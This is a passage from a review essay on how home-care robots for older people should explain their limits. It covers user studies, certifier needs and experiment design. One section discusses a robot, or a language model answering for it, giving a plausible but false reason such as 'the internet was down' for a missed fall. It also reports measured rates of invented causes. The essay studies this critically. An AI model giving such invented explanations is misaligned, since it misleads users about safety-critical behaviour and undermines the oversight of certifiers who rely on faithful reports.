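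These participants wanted to cut the chat from alerts, but that does not mean older people need less information. Another woman imagined the alert "Your husband might have fallen" and said it would only worry her. If the robot added that it had heard a thud and then no movement for five minutes, she would know to drop everything. Her version is longer, but it gives her evidence for deciding whether to run. One participant also wanted to know the worst that could happen if she did not act at once, a question about risk that a certifier might also ask.

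Confidence scores are the clearest example of lay users needing different information rather than less. Most participants were wary of a bare percentage. One woman, told that the robot was 92% confident, wanted to know what that was based on. A certifier would ask the same of a claim of 92% accuracy, but it would need the number of trials and the test conditions, which would not help her. She would be satisfied to hear that the smoke detector had gone off. A few participants, especially those with technical backgrounds, were more tolerant of numbers. One suggested grouping the percentages into ranges, with anything above 90% described as very high confidence.

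Some participants with no training in robotics asked about limitations. One man said his watch often gave odd readings when he sweated on a walk, and he asked whether the robot would detect its own errors. He knew about the watch's fault from using it, which supports the idea that people ask about failures they have already experienced. A user may therefore not ask about the bathroom door, because she may first encounter that limitation when she falls.

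#### News for the family

Participants also wanted explanations to tell families how the person using the robot was doing, a purpose that has no counterpart in certification. One woman imagined a summary at the end of the day saying that the robot had twice reminded her husband to eat and had suggested a rest during his walk. Others thought their children would like to see such messages. If the robot reported two smoke alerts in a week, a daughter might realise that something was wrong with her mother rather than the stove. These explanations would therefore also reveal information that the person might not want to share.

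Most participants wanted a short answer first, with more detail on request. A single statement that allowed no further questions reminded one woman of the chatbots on company websites.

These findings concern a robot that existed only in drawings, so nobody received a false alarm or an incorrect explanation. Mathur and colleagues did not set out to compare partners with and without mild cognitive impairment, and saw no strong differences between them. Such a comparison would be useful for safety warnings, because somebody with a poor memory may understand that the bathroom door should stay open but forget it a few days later.

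### The same facts in a warmer voice

A later experiment gives a reason to be careful with ratings of any kind. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) recruited 140 older adults online, with an average age of 66. Participants listened to a fictional voice assistant explain its reminders and alerts to a man living alone. Some explanations referred to past conversations and others to sensor data.

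Sensor-based explanations scored higher on five of seven measures, including trust and satisfaction, and did especially well in emergencies. This fits the interviews with the couples. But the average differences were small, with trust rising by 0.10 points on a five-point scale and satisfaction by 0.18.

The researchers also varied the assistant's personality while keeping the facts the same. When asked why it had mentioned the rubbish, for example, a considerate version said that the bin was full and it thought a reminder might be helpful. A blunt version said that the bin was full and told the man to take it out now. Participants gave the considerate version higher ratings for trust, willingness to rely on the assistant, and satisfaction with the explanations. A randomly chosen participant from the considerate group would be more satisfied with the explanations than one from the blunt group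 about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

The satisfaction questionnaire is meant to measure how well people feel they understand the system. Participants with the considerate assistant therefore felt they understood it better, although it gave them no extra facts. A maker could raise its robot's scores by rewriting the warning about the bathroom door in a kinder tone, but the scores would not measure whether anyone remembered the warning.

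### Five errands in people's own homes

Storyboards cannot reproduce the experience of waiting for a slow machine. Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Explain*, took a real robot into the homes of eight people with an average age of 82, all residents of sheltered housing for independent older people. Caregivers had suggested that fetching things would be a useful task. The robot was partly autonomous, and each participant sent it on five errands:

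1. It described its plan before setting out and succeeded.
2. It warned beforehand that it might not find the object, might be unable to reach it or might struggle to pick it up. It then succeeded.
3. It failed to grasp the object.
4. It failed to reach its destination, and described afterwards what had happened.
5. It succeeded, and the researcher asked the participant how they thought the robot made its decisions.

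At first people enjoyed hearing the robot talk, but they soon cared more about whether it could do the job. They generally wanted short, direct explanations. One participant asked not to be overwhelmed any further and told the researchers to let the robot go for the bottle.

Participants became more interested in detail after the two failures, because knowing the cause would let them do something about it. One who had sent the robot for an orange wanted to be told that an obstacle had stopped it, and would then have gone to see what the obstacle was. This participant did not want to understand path planning.

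On the last errand, participants showed little interest in how the robot made decisions, and some wanted to instruct it instead. After asking for the remote control and watching the robot search for it, one participant wondered whether it would be quicker to tell the robot that the remote was in the bedroom. These participants knew their homes better than the robot did but lacked a way to pass that knowledge on. They needed one sentence about which instructions the robot accepts, not a description of its search algorithm.

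#### How the preferences changed

Love and colleagues later invited the participants to discuss the robot in groups. Six came, three to each group, and the two groups disagreed. The first liked longer explanations because a talking robot was company. The second wanted explanations as short as possible, and preferably none, even after a failure.

Some participants had changed their minds. The participant who had not wanted to be overwhelmed with information about the bottle joined the first group and now said the robot's talking was pleasant because it was company. The one who had wanted to hear about the obstacle joined the second group and complained about having to wait for a robot to explain itself.

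Love and colleagues do not regard this as irrational. They think people form their preferences while using a robot and talking about it, so the setting affects those preferences. The robot was slow and sometimes got stuck, and in both groups people who saw it as clumsy tended to want it to talk less. Some participants also thought it was meant for people who had more trouble moving about than they did, and someone who can walk to the kitchen and pick up the orange does not need a long explanation of the robot's failure to do so.

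Eight people with two staged failures each can't settle much about older people in general, and the stakes were low, since the worst likely outcome was not getting an orange. But the changes of mind are informative. A maker that had asked for opinions only in the second group might have removed the failure explanations that the same people had found useful at home. Where a discussion is held may affect people's opinions of explanations, but it doesn't affect whether the example robot can see through a bathroom door.

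### When a vague reason is not enough

There was earlier evidence that people can be given too little information. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, asked 162 people online to read about a household robot that could not do what its user had asked. In one story, the user tells it to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but somebody is painting the counter and has told the robot to keep off it. In most versions, the robot puts the groceries on the table instead.

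Every participant saw four versions of one such story. In the first, the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three, it carried out its alternative and gave a fuller explanation each time.

| What the robot explained | Responses calling the explanation helpful | Responses calling the robot's action appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the type of problem, such as a conflict with an existing rule | 58% | 47.5% |
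| The reason for the problem | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| The reason for the problem and for the alternative | 93.2% | 76.5% |

When the robot named only the type of problem, 45.8% of responses called the explanation insufficient. One participant asked which rules the robot meant and did not know what to do with the information, the same complaint as the one about the orange. "A conflict with an existing rule" is short and accurate but gives the user nothing to act on. "Someone is painting the counter" explains why the groceries are on the table and why she should not lean on the counter.

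The right-hand column should be read with some caution. People judged the robot's alternative more appropriate when it came with a fuller explanation, but they may have been persuaded by the explanation rather than understood the action better. Explanations did not always persuade people. In another story, the robot could not walk the dogs and opened the back door for them instead, and 65% of participants considered this inappropriate, often because the dogs could escape and anyone could walk in.

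Lee and colleagues then had 24 people interact with a physical robot that explained similar decisions, shown in pictures. Seven of the eight people who faced decisions that put safety at risk stressed the value of detailed reasons. Several also wanted the robot to stop and consult them before doing anything else. For minor complications, such as toys sorted into the wrong boxes, people were content with a summary and the option to ask for more.

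Participants who wanted detail when safety was at risk and older couples who wanted short alerts may have been responding to different situations. In the stories about dogs and children, the robot had met an obstacle and the user had time to decide what it should do next. In the kitchen fire, the decision was obvious and there was no time. Age may also have played a part, since the participants who wanted detail averaged 26 online and 32 in person. The two studies can't separate these explanations, but time seems the more natural one.

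The user studies suggest that lay users need different information from certifiers, not just less of it. People wanted to know little about the robot's inner workings, but they did want to know what had happened that day, what evidence there was for an alarm, and what had caused a failure they could fix. Much of this never enters a certifier's file. The studies are less helpful on whether users need to know which tasks the robot does badly, the other part of Winikoff and colleagues' remark, because they did not establish what happens to people who lack this information.

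### Asking, preferring and needing

What people ask, what they prefer and what they need to know to stay safe can be quite different. The example robot's three limitations show how these can differ for a woman who lives alone.

| Limitation | What she might ask | What she might prefer | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drops wet glasses | Why did you drop that? | A short apology, or silence | That there may be broken glass on the floor |
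| It misses falls behind closed doors | Nothing, if she has never thought about it | Not to hear about falls at bedtime | That it will not call for help, so she should leave the door open or wear her pendant |
| It cannot tell whether she has swallowed a pill | Did you remind me? | A friendly yes | That a reminder does not prove she took the tablet |

She needs a fact for her safety if she would probably make a dangerous decision without it and a safer one with it. If she can do nothing about a serious danger, knowing about it does not make her safer, although she may have a right to know for other reasons. A fact that changes her decisions but not her risk, such as which cup the robot brings fastest, is merely convenient.

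By this definition, a researcher has to find out what a user needs by telling some users about the closed door and not others, then comparing what they do. Asking a user would not work, because she would have to know about the door already to say that she needed to know about it.

Preferences still matter for safety, because an explanation that annoys people may never reach them. The second group in the fetching study would probably have switched off the robot's voice if they could, and would then have missed any spoken warning about the door. The user's needs determine the content of the warning. Her preferences should influence its length, tone and timing, but a maker shouldn't let them decide whether to include it.

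Wachowiak and colleagues recorded the questions people ask and how important they consider them. The studies of storyboards, errands and groceries recorded what people prefer or find helpful. None of these studies tested whether an explanation helped anyone predict when a robot would fail or behave more safely afterwards. Love and colleagues came closest when they used the fifth errand to explore how participants thought the robot worked, but the participants were more interested in telling it where to look.

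Some participants who read about the groceries said the explanations had taught them the robot's limits. One concluded that next time they could just say "kitchen" instead of naming the table, because the robot seemed "capable of knowing what is best to do". That is a lot to infer from one well-explained decision. The participant felt better informed but might have been wrong, and only a test could have shown whether they understood the robot's limits.

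### An experiment that could settle it

Other researchers have already built parts of such a test. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people received information about how well a robot performed and then said how confident they were that it would succeed at a task. Only one kind of information tested, a type of task success rate, made their predictions significantly more accurate. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Satisfaction ratings might never have shown how often people were still wrong, even with this useful figure. People also asked for information about the robot's capabilities and failures.

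*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) focuses on one limitation, the robot's field of view. It measures understanding as the percentage of objects that people correctly judge to be inside or outside that field, and it measures their confidence separately. We would want to know almost exactly the same things about the example robot, but for a person on the floor instead of objects.

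Researchers can also run controlled comparisons with people of the right age. For *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 18 people aged 74 to 90 from a community for independent older people and compared ways of communicating with a robot in an empty apartment there. Sixteen had no experience with autonomous robots.

An experiment on the example robot could combine these methods. To separate less information from different information, it should vary the amount and the content independently, which gives four versions of the user's guide:

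| | One page | Six pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut down from the certifier's file** | Main parts, overall success rates, main hazards | The same topics in more detail |
| **Written around her decisions** | Where the robot can see her, what a reminder proves, how to tell that it is offline | The same topics with more examples from different homes |

Each participant would receive one version of the guide at random and live with the robot for a few days in a furnished flat. The researcher would then describe ten situations and ask whether the robot would call for help in each. If the two one-page guides worked equally well, and as well as the longer ones, lay users would need less information. If the guides written around users' decisions worked better at both lengths, they would need different information. The longer guides might also do worse than the shorter ones if people stopped reading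 before they reached the page about doors.

The researcher should count false security separately from unnecessary caution, because a single score for correct answers would not distinguish them. Suppose the robot would call for help in eight of the ten situations. A participant who believes that it always calls gets 80%, but either of her two mistakes could leave her on the floor all night. Another participant, who wrongly thinks that it can't see her behind the sofa or in the dark, also gets 80%, but her mistakes only make her more careful.

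Asking "What if you fell with the bathroom door shut?" also gives participants a hint that doors matter. To find out what people remember a month later, the researcher would have to question participants who had not taken the first test, or hide the door among many other details.

The study would also need more people than most in-person studies so far have had. Suppose 60% of people with one kind of guide know that the robot will miss a fall behind the door, compared with 80% of people with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 80 people for each kind of guide, 160 in all. The same people could also be used to compare the two lengths, because half would have the short guide and half the long one. Finding out whether the best length depends on the content would take considerably more people.

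A further experiment would have to establish what certifiers need. It could give trained assessors different parts of the robot's file and ask whether they would approve the robot for people who live alone. A fact would count as something the certifier needs if leaving it out led assessors to approve a robot they would otherwise have rejected. Researchers could then work out how much of the older person's list is missing from the certifier's.

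Correct answers are only a proxy for safe behaviour, so the researcher could also observe, without mentioning it, whether participants leave the bathroom door open and where they put their pendants at night. During this observation, a separate sensor and a person on duty would have to cover the bathroom, so that nobody's safety depended on which guide they had received. Some participants would probably answer every question about the door correctly but still shut it out of lifelong habit. A better explanation would do little for them, so the maker would do better to fit the second sensor.

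## Whether a simple explanation can mislead the user

Every guide in that experiment would tell the truth about the bathroom door, but a robot that answers questions aloud might not. Researchers disagree about whether it must always be truthful. The user wants a short answer she can follow, and sometimes the easiest one to give is a reason that sounds right but may not be true.

Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that when a service robot does something surprising, an explanation the user will understand or accept may be better than a true one. It must still account plausibly for the robot's behaviour wherever the user is likely to see it. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they require the system's real decision process. On this view, the older person could receive an explanation that is plausible but not necessarily true,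 even though the certifier must receive an accurate one.

The paper first appeared in the journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz* in 2018, although a copy posted online in February 2026 makes it look recent. Its age matters because language models can now make up a fluent reason for almost anything a robot does, which was much harder in 2018.

### Source, Depth and Scope

Sheh and Monteath classify explanations along three dimensions.

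An explanation's *source* is where its information comes from. An *introspective* explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a *post-hoc rationalisation* comes from elsewhere, such as a second program that works out a reason that fits the robot's outward behaviour. Many explanations fall between the two.

They use *depth* to mean something narrower than the amount of detail. An *attribute* explanation covers how the system used what it observed in the current situation. A *model* explanation also covers how training data or earlier experience led the system to decide that way. In their example, a robot goes the long way round a building "because Fred told me to go that way last week".

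*Scope* resembles the distinction between local and global explanations. A *justification* concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, and *teaching* covers anything more general, including how much something would have to change for the system to decide differently.

For the example robot's fall detector, the dimensions might look like this:

| Dimension | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
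| Source | Post-hoc: a separate program guesses that the internet was down | Introspective: the detector's own record shows that no person was in view |
| Depth | Attribute: "I look for a person lying on the floor" | Model: "I learned from recordings of falls in open rooms" |
| Scope | Justification: "I didn't call on Tuesday because I couldn't see you" | Teaching: "I never see falls behind a closed door" |

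Sheh and Monteath appear to have swapped two labels in their passage on compliance. They ask for a "Scope of Model" and a Depth of Justification or Teaching, but they define Model as a Depth, and Justification and Teaching as Scopes. With the labels corrected, they hold that a certifier needs introspective explanations that go back to the training data, both for single decisions and for the system's general behaviour.

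Their case for plausible explanations starts from the observation that any decision has endless possible explanations, but only one matches what the system did. That introspective explanation may be useless to a person, as with a printout of every number in a neural network, which nobody could understand. People also often can't give the real reasons for their own actions.

These are good reasons to simplify, but they don't justify saying something false. The maker can leave out the numbers and still choose a true sentence that the woman understands. Winikoff and colleagues think an invented reason may be worse than none. The draft IEEE standard also rules out invented reasons because it requires honesty. Winfield and colleagues take "honest" to mean neither false nor deceptive, and they make no exception for users.

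Sheh and Monteath also give a reason not to apply their own advice to a fall detector. They say that when people use an explanation to predict how a critical system will behave, it is vital to know whether the explanation is introspective or post-hoc, and they warn that an end user may be unable to tell. A woman who decides where to leave her alarm pendant is making such a prediction.

### A false reason for a missed fall

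Suppose a user slips in the bathroom with the door shut. She is bruised but gets up by herself, and asks the robot why it didn't call her daughter. It didn't call because it couldn't see her, but it tells her that the internet was down.

She has no reason to doubt this. The robot does need the internet to make a call, and the connection has failed before. From now on she checks the light on the router before she goes to bed, leaves her pendant on the bedside table and shuts the bathroom door as usual.

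| Her next fall | What the false reason leads her to expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Living room, internet working | A call | A call |
| Living room, internet down | No call | No call |
| Bathroom with the door shut, internet down | No call | No call |
| Bathroom with the door shut, internet working | A call | No call |

The false reason gives the right prediction in three of the four cases, and she could live with the robot for years without encountering the fourth. It therefore seems to satisfy Sheh and Monteath's condition, since it is plausible in the situations she is likely to see. The condition fails for rare events, such as the falls that a fall detector is meant to detect.

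If the robot leaves a glass on the counter and wrongly tells her it did so because she seemed to have finished her drink, the error matters much less. She might finish the next drink faster, or tell the robot to wait. Misleading her is still a poor way to treat her, but the resulting mistakes are minor and she will soon notice them. The two sides therefore disagree less about explaining a robot's route around a building than about explaining a missed fall. They disagree when the user will rely on the explanation in a situation she has not yet seen.

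A certifier could expose the false reason with a test that Winikoff and colleagues describe, which varies the supposed reason and checks whether the behaviour changes. The certifier shuts the bathroom door and drops a dummy with the internet working. The robot does not call, so the connection was not the reason, or at least not the only one. The certifier then opens the door and drops the dummy again, and the robot calls.

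Winikoff and colleagues consider an explanation most reliable if it comes directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what the system did and the factors it used. If a separate model produces the explanations, its developers have to show through testing that the reasons it gives match the real ones.

### How a short answer can stay true

A simple explanation can mislead the user if it omits a condition that affects their safety. For example, a robot that says "I call for help if you fall" needs to add only two words to make this true: "I call for help if I see you fall." Leaving out how the camera recognises a fall does no harm.

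*The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) shows how a program can shorten an explanation without inventing anything. The method is for software agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is information the agent holds, which may be wrong. Each plan has a condition, and the agent can choose the plan only when it believes the condition holds.

Take the glass on the counter. A much simplified log from the example robot might contain these entries:

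1. Errand 7: goal added, bring a glass of water.
2. Errand 7: plan chosen, carry a glass from the kitchen, because a clean glass is on the rack.
3. Errand 7: belief added, the glass is slipping.
4. Errand 8: goal added, remind her about her tablet.
5. Errand 7: plan chosen, put the object on the nearest surface, because the glass is slipping.
6. Errand 7: action, put the glass on the counter.

When she presses the button, the program starts at entry 6 and searches back to entry 5, the most recent choice of a plan that included this action. It then finds the belief that satisfied the plan's condition, which is entry 3. It skips the tablet entry because that belongs to another errand. Koeman and colleagues give each of the agent's intentions its own number for this purpose, since an agent may switch between jobs.

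The program could trace its reasons back to the moment someone switched the robot on. For ordinary users, Koeman and colleagues stop the trace by default at the reason for choosing the plan or the reason for starting the job. A dictionary written for that robot then translates the program's symbols into ordinary language. The user gets the explanation "I put the glass on the counter because I believed it was slipping" and can click on the belief to see its source, such as a grip sensor reading.

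The program shortens the answer by leaving out most of a true chain of reasons, without replacing any of them with something easier to accept. The log stays manageable because it records changes in the agent's beliefs and goals instead of its full state at every moment.

An explanation can be faithful to the robot's reasoning and still be wrong about what happened. If the grip sensor is faulty, the robot will truthfully report that it believed the glass was slipping when the glass was secure. The words "I believed" are therefore worth keeping in the explanation to the user, even though they make it longer.

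The prototype also answers only questions about what the robot did, believed or wanted, so it could explain the glass but not the missing phone call. Koeman and colleagues left "why not?" questions for later. They had not formally tested the prototype with users, but they showed sample explanations to the developers of a drone program for inspecting oil rigs and wind farms, who thought that expert operators would find them useful. The wording would need work before an 82-year-old could use it, since one sample log includes the entry "added achieve 'the robot is holding rubble' to the agent's goals".

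### Why this and not that?

A log can contain too many true reasons. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff shortens the answer by asking what the user expected instead. BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents work much like those of Koeman and colleagues. What the robot did is the *fact*, and the alternative is the *foil*.

The agent in the coffee example has six reasons for fetching its own staff card:

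- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office, where there is another coffee machine.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
- It preferred coffee from the kitchen to coffee from the shop.

If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, most of these reasons are irrelevant, because either card would have led to the same coffee in the same kitchen. The program removes the goals and conditions shared by the actual choice and the alternative, along with the reasons for earlier actions. It keeps the differences, which are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

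Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones, using 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. A robot with many abilities could therefore still give short answers.

He then surveyed people online about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

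On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. Median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. When all participants later compared the two kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

Winikoff suggests that a badly chosen foil may explain one of the preferences for the full version. The contrastive answer explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which people may have wanted to know. The same could happen if the woman asks why the glass is on the counter. She probably means "instead of in my hand". A program that assumes she means "instead of on the table" could truthfully answer that the counter was nearer, without telling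 her that the glass was wet. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

Full explanations lowered people's confidence in the system's choice in two situations, compared with no explanation. Winikoff suggests this may be because they were too long or complex. Both systems were behaving sensibly, so higher trust was appropriate, but the survey could not show whether contrastive answers would also raise trust in a robot that was wrong. Only two people in the sample were over 64, and nobody was 75 or older.

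### When a language model fills the gaps

The log-based methods suit robots with explicit goals and plans. Many newer robots instead use a language model to answer questions, so users can ask in their own words. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the robot's real abilities, decisions and records may make up an answer.

Suppose the daughter asks on Sunday why the robot didn't call on Tuesday. The model's input shows that no call went out, but has no record of what the camera saw. The model has learned from text that calls often fail because of a bad connection, so "The internet was down" is a plausible answer, and the model can produce it without any intention to deceive.

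The usual remedy is to make the model look things up, a method known as *retrieval-augmented generation*. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a version for robots that works in three steps:

1. While the robot works, a program stores its log entries in a database that it can search by meaning.
2. When someone asks a question, the program finds the entries most relevant to it.
3. The language model receives the question with those entries and summarises them in an answer.

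Searching also avoids giving the model weeks of logs at once. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) reports that researchers proposed retrieval from robot logs partly because language models can handle only a limited amount of text. It says they later added a model that also processes images.

But retrieval can only find what the robot recorded. A log of actions has no entry for a fall that the detector missed. To answer the daughter truthfully, the robot would have to record when it could not see the user, for example "22:10, user entered bathroom, door closed, no view". Makers rarely need such entries to run a robot, so someone has to anticipate the question.

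#### Measuring invented reasons

Even a complete log may not be enough. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) reports a direct test of faithfulness on a simulated robot that leads memory exercises. The robot gives its user a sequence to repeat, then moves on, repeats the sequence, offers encouragement or stops. A *behaviour tree*, a branching plan of conditions and actions, determines what it does.

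The test resembles the one with the dummy and the door:

1. The researchers ran the exercise with a typical simulated user.
2. They changed one thing about the user, for example by setting memory to zero, and ran it again.
3. They found the first point at which the robot behaved differently and asked why it had done this instead of what it did before.
4. They checked whether the explanation included the thing they had changed.

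The researchers' method uses a causal model built from the behaviour tree and knowledge about the user and the task. It tries out changes in this model to see which would have altered the robot's decision. The researchers gave two language models the same information, including the raw log and examples of correct explanations, and required each to give either one reason or several.

| Method | Explanations that included the real cause | Runs with an invented variable |
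|---|---|---|
| Causal method | 100% | None |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 |

An invented variable is one that exists in neither the behaviour tree nor the description of the user and task. Some had names close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", had no counterpart.

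These figures are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Both language models were small enough to run on one computer, and the larger has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The test is also strict when an answer gives only one reason, because a decision can have several real causes and the model might name one other than the cause the test expects. When the researchers counted other valid causes, the scores ranged from 4% to 59%. Still, the result shows that access to the right log doesn't by itself make an explanation faithful, so a maker also has to test the answers.

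The causal method has limits too, despite its perfect score. It assumes that the same conditions always lead to the same behaviour, and it can miss causes that its model of the world leaves out. It also returned about ten explanations per question on average, and up to 37, so someone would still have to choose which to give an older person.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a different check, withholding the robot's own model from the prompt to see whether common sense is enough to produce correct explanations. A maker could do the same with the example robot's log. If the answers were equally fluent with and without the log, their fluency would not be evidence that the system had used it.

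Users' ratings can't replace these tests. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people compared three designs for a robot's explanations. They rated the design with richer, more actionable information as more complete than one alternative and more useful than the other. The apparent gains in the robot's dependability were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. An invented reason, such as "The internet was down, so check the router," can also be detailed and actionable.

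False answers can also have causes other than missing records, as the denials in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations showed. The daughter should therefore be able to compare the answer with the log herself.

### Do explanations change how far people rely on a robot?

If the robot truthfully tells the woman that it cannot see through doors, she may still trust it too much. Researchers call this *over-reliance*, which means following or depending on a machine when it is wrong or unsuitable.

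*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known experiment which shows that trust and behaviour can be only loosely connected. Forty people aged 19 to 60 each visited a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. In one condition the robot worked correctly, and in the other it carried out a choice wrongly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

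The robot then asked visitors to do four odd things: throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. When asked to explain themselves, 65% said, in effect, that they had just followed instructions.

Another 20% mentioned that they were in an experiment, though the categories could overlap. They may have trusted the university rather than the robot. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) found that people's willingness to comply also depended on the request, including whether they could undo its effects. In an evacuation study by the engineer Paul Robinette, described in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, all the volunteers followed a robot's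 directions however well it had performed before. The researchers suspected that time pressure had led the volunteers to treat the robot as an authority figure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

Neither experiment tested explanations, but Salem and colleagues raised a case close to the example robot's pill reminder, in which a malfunctioning robot repeats the same reminder and a person with dementia takes an overdose.

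#### A robot that contradicts the user's memory

In a recent successor study, *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online a video of a home health robot. At four o'clock, the robot tells its user to take a medicine that the user remembers having to take at five. Participants imagined themselves as the user and decided what to do.

When questioned, one version of the robot only repeated its information. The other gave an explanation with system records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was, through greetings, gestures and empathy.

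Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot, including 63% of those who heard the explanation and 73% of those who did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the robot's sociability had no significant effect either. But with 83 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would require nearly 290 people in each group.

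The explanation did change whom people blamed:

| Most likely reason for the discrepancy | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made another mistake | 50% | 22% |
| The robot was wrong or had a fault | 20% | 19% |
| Somebody else changed the information | 5% | 35% |

Without the explanation, half of the participants assumed the human was at fault, and 87% of all those who assumed this followed the robot. An older woman who already worries about her memory might be even more likely to blame herself. An explanation that shows who changed the schedule gives her a reason to phone her daughter before she takes the tablet.

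However, 46% of participants who blamed the robot still took the medicine when it told them to, as did 34% of those who thought somebody else had changed the information. These are the clearest cases of over-reliance in the study. The overall figure of 68% is harder to judge, because nobody told participants which time was correct, and following a medical schedule over one's own memory can be sensible. The participants' average age was 41, and none of them was deciding whether to take a real tablet.

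Wang and colleagues found that the explanation changed blame but had no significant effect on trust ratings, so a researcher who looked only at those ratings would have missed the change. Looking only at blame might have led the researcher to expect a bigger change in what people did.

#### Admitting a mistake

A robot can also discourage over-reliance by acknowledging its failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), both the type of failure and the robot's awareness of it affected people's trust, and the effect of awareness depended on the type of failure. When the robot froze, showing awareness didn't significantly change how people perceived its intelligence. An apology that works after the robot drops a cup may therefore have little effect after another kind of failure. After a fall behind the door, the example robot couldn't apologize, because it wouldn't know that it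 had failed.

Trust ratings also don't measure what people would risk on the robot. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) measures this with bets, paying its 326 online participants according to whether they bet correctly on the robot's success. Unlike a trust rating, a bet has consequences, though much smaller ones than leaving off a pendant.

#### Text, certainty and the rare case

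*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper on AI advice outside robotics, cites evidence that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. It therefore proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. A home robot following this approach would explain a sensible reminder to someone about to ignore it. A supporting explanation would be the wrong remedy for someone who already trusts the fall detector too much.

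*Engaging with AI* (2025) compares how often people follow an AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Written explanations left their reliance largely unchanged, while information about how certain the AI was significantly improved how accurately they relied on it. Older couples were wary of bare percentages, but a robot can also convey how certain it is without a number, for example by saying "I can't see you in there."

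Counting right and wrong advice separately is important, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot is right 90% of the time, and people follow its advice 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They make the correct decision in 66% of cases. A persuasive explanation then raises the share who follow the advice to 85%, both when the robot is right and when it is wrong. Correct decisions rise to 78%, and the maker can report that its explanation improved people's judgement. But when the robot is wrong, the share of people who resist its advice has fallen from 30% to 15%.

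## Which limitations the user must understand, and who decides

Explanations alone have not reliably stopped people from relying on a robot too much, so a maker can't just list every limitation it knows of and expect the user to act on all of them. It has to choose the few that she must understand. It can work these out from the hazards in five steps:

1. List the ways in which someone could come to harm, including harm that happens because the robot does nothing.
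2. Remove each hazard by design or guard against it, as far as possible.
3. Among the risks that remain, find those that only the user can reduce.
4. For each of these, write down what she would have to do, when, and what she must know in order to do it.
5. Test whether people like her know it.

The first two steps are routine for safety engineers. The third takes most of the remaining risks off the user's list, because she can do nothing about them. A risk that her daughter or an installer could reduce just as well can also be left off, if somebody has asked them to reduce it.

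### The three limitations, step by step

Dropped glasses are the easy case. If the robot drops one, the user could cut herself on the pieces or slip in the puddle. Even if the maker supplies the lidded cup and the slip sensor, she may still send the robot for her own tumblers because she prefers them, and only she can decide not to. But she doesn't have to understand the robot's grip, or even remember to use the cup, if the maker prints "Use this cup" on the robot's tray.

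If the maker fits a second fall sensor in the bathroom, the main risk becomes the sensor's battery instead of the closed door. The sensor could message the user's daughter when the battery runs low, and if the daughter lives nearby, the user has nothing to remember. If the daughter lives abroad, the user has to notice a red light and know that the robot can't get help to her in the bathroom until someone changes the battery. Until then, she should wear her pendant. A cheaper robot without the second sensor would be much more work for her, because she would have to remember the door on every trip to the bathroom.

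The pill is the hardest case because a dispenser that releases one dose at a time can't control the old box of the same tablets in the kitchen cupboard. If the user finds the tray empty but can't remember swallowing anything, she might take another tablet from the box. She must know that an empty tray doesn't show whether she swallowed the dose, and that she should ring the pharmacist before taking a tablet from anywhere else. Her daughter must know this too, because her mother is likely to ask her.

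| Limitation | What the certifier must know | What the user must do differently |
|---|---|---|
| It drops wet glasses | Drop rates for dry, damp and wet cups, the number of trials, and how often the slip sensor reacts in time | Send it for the lidded cup, and put shoes on before going to look at a breakage |
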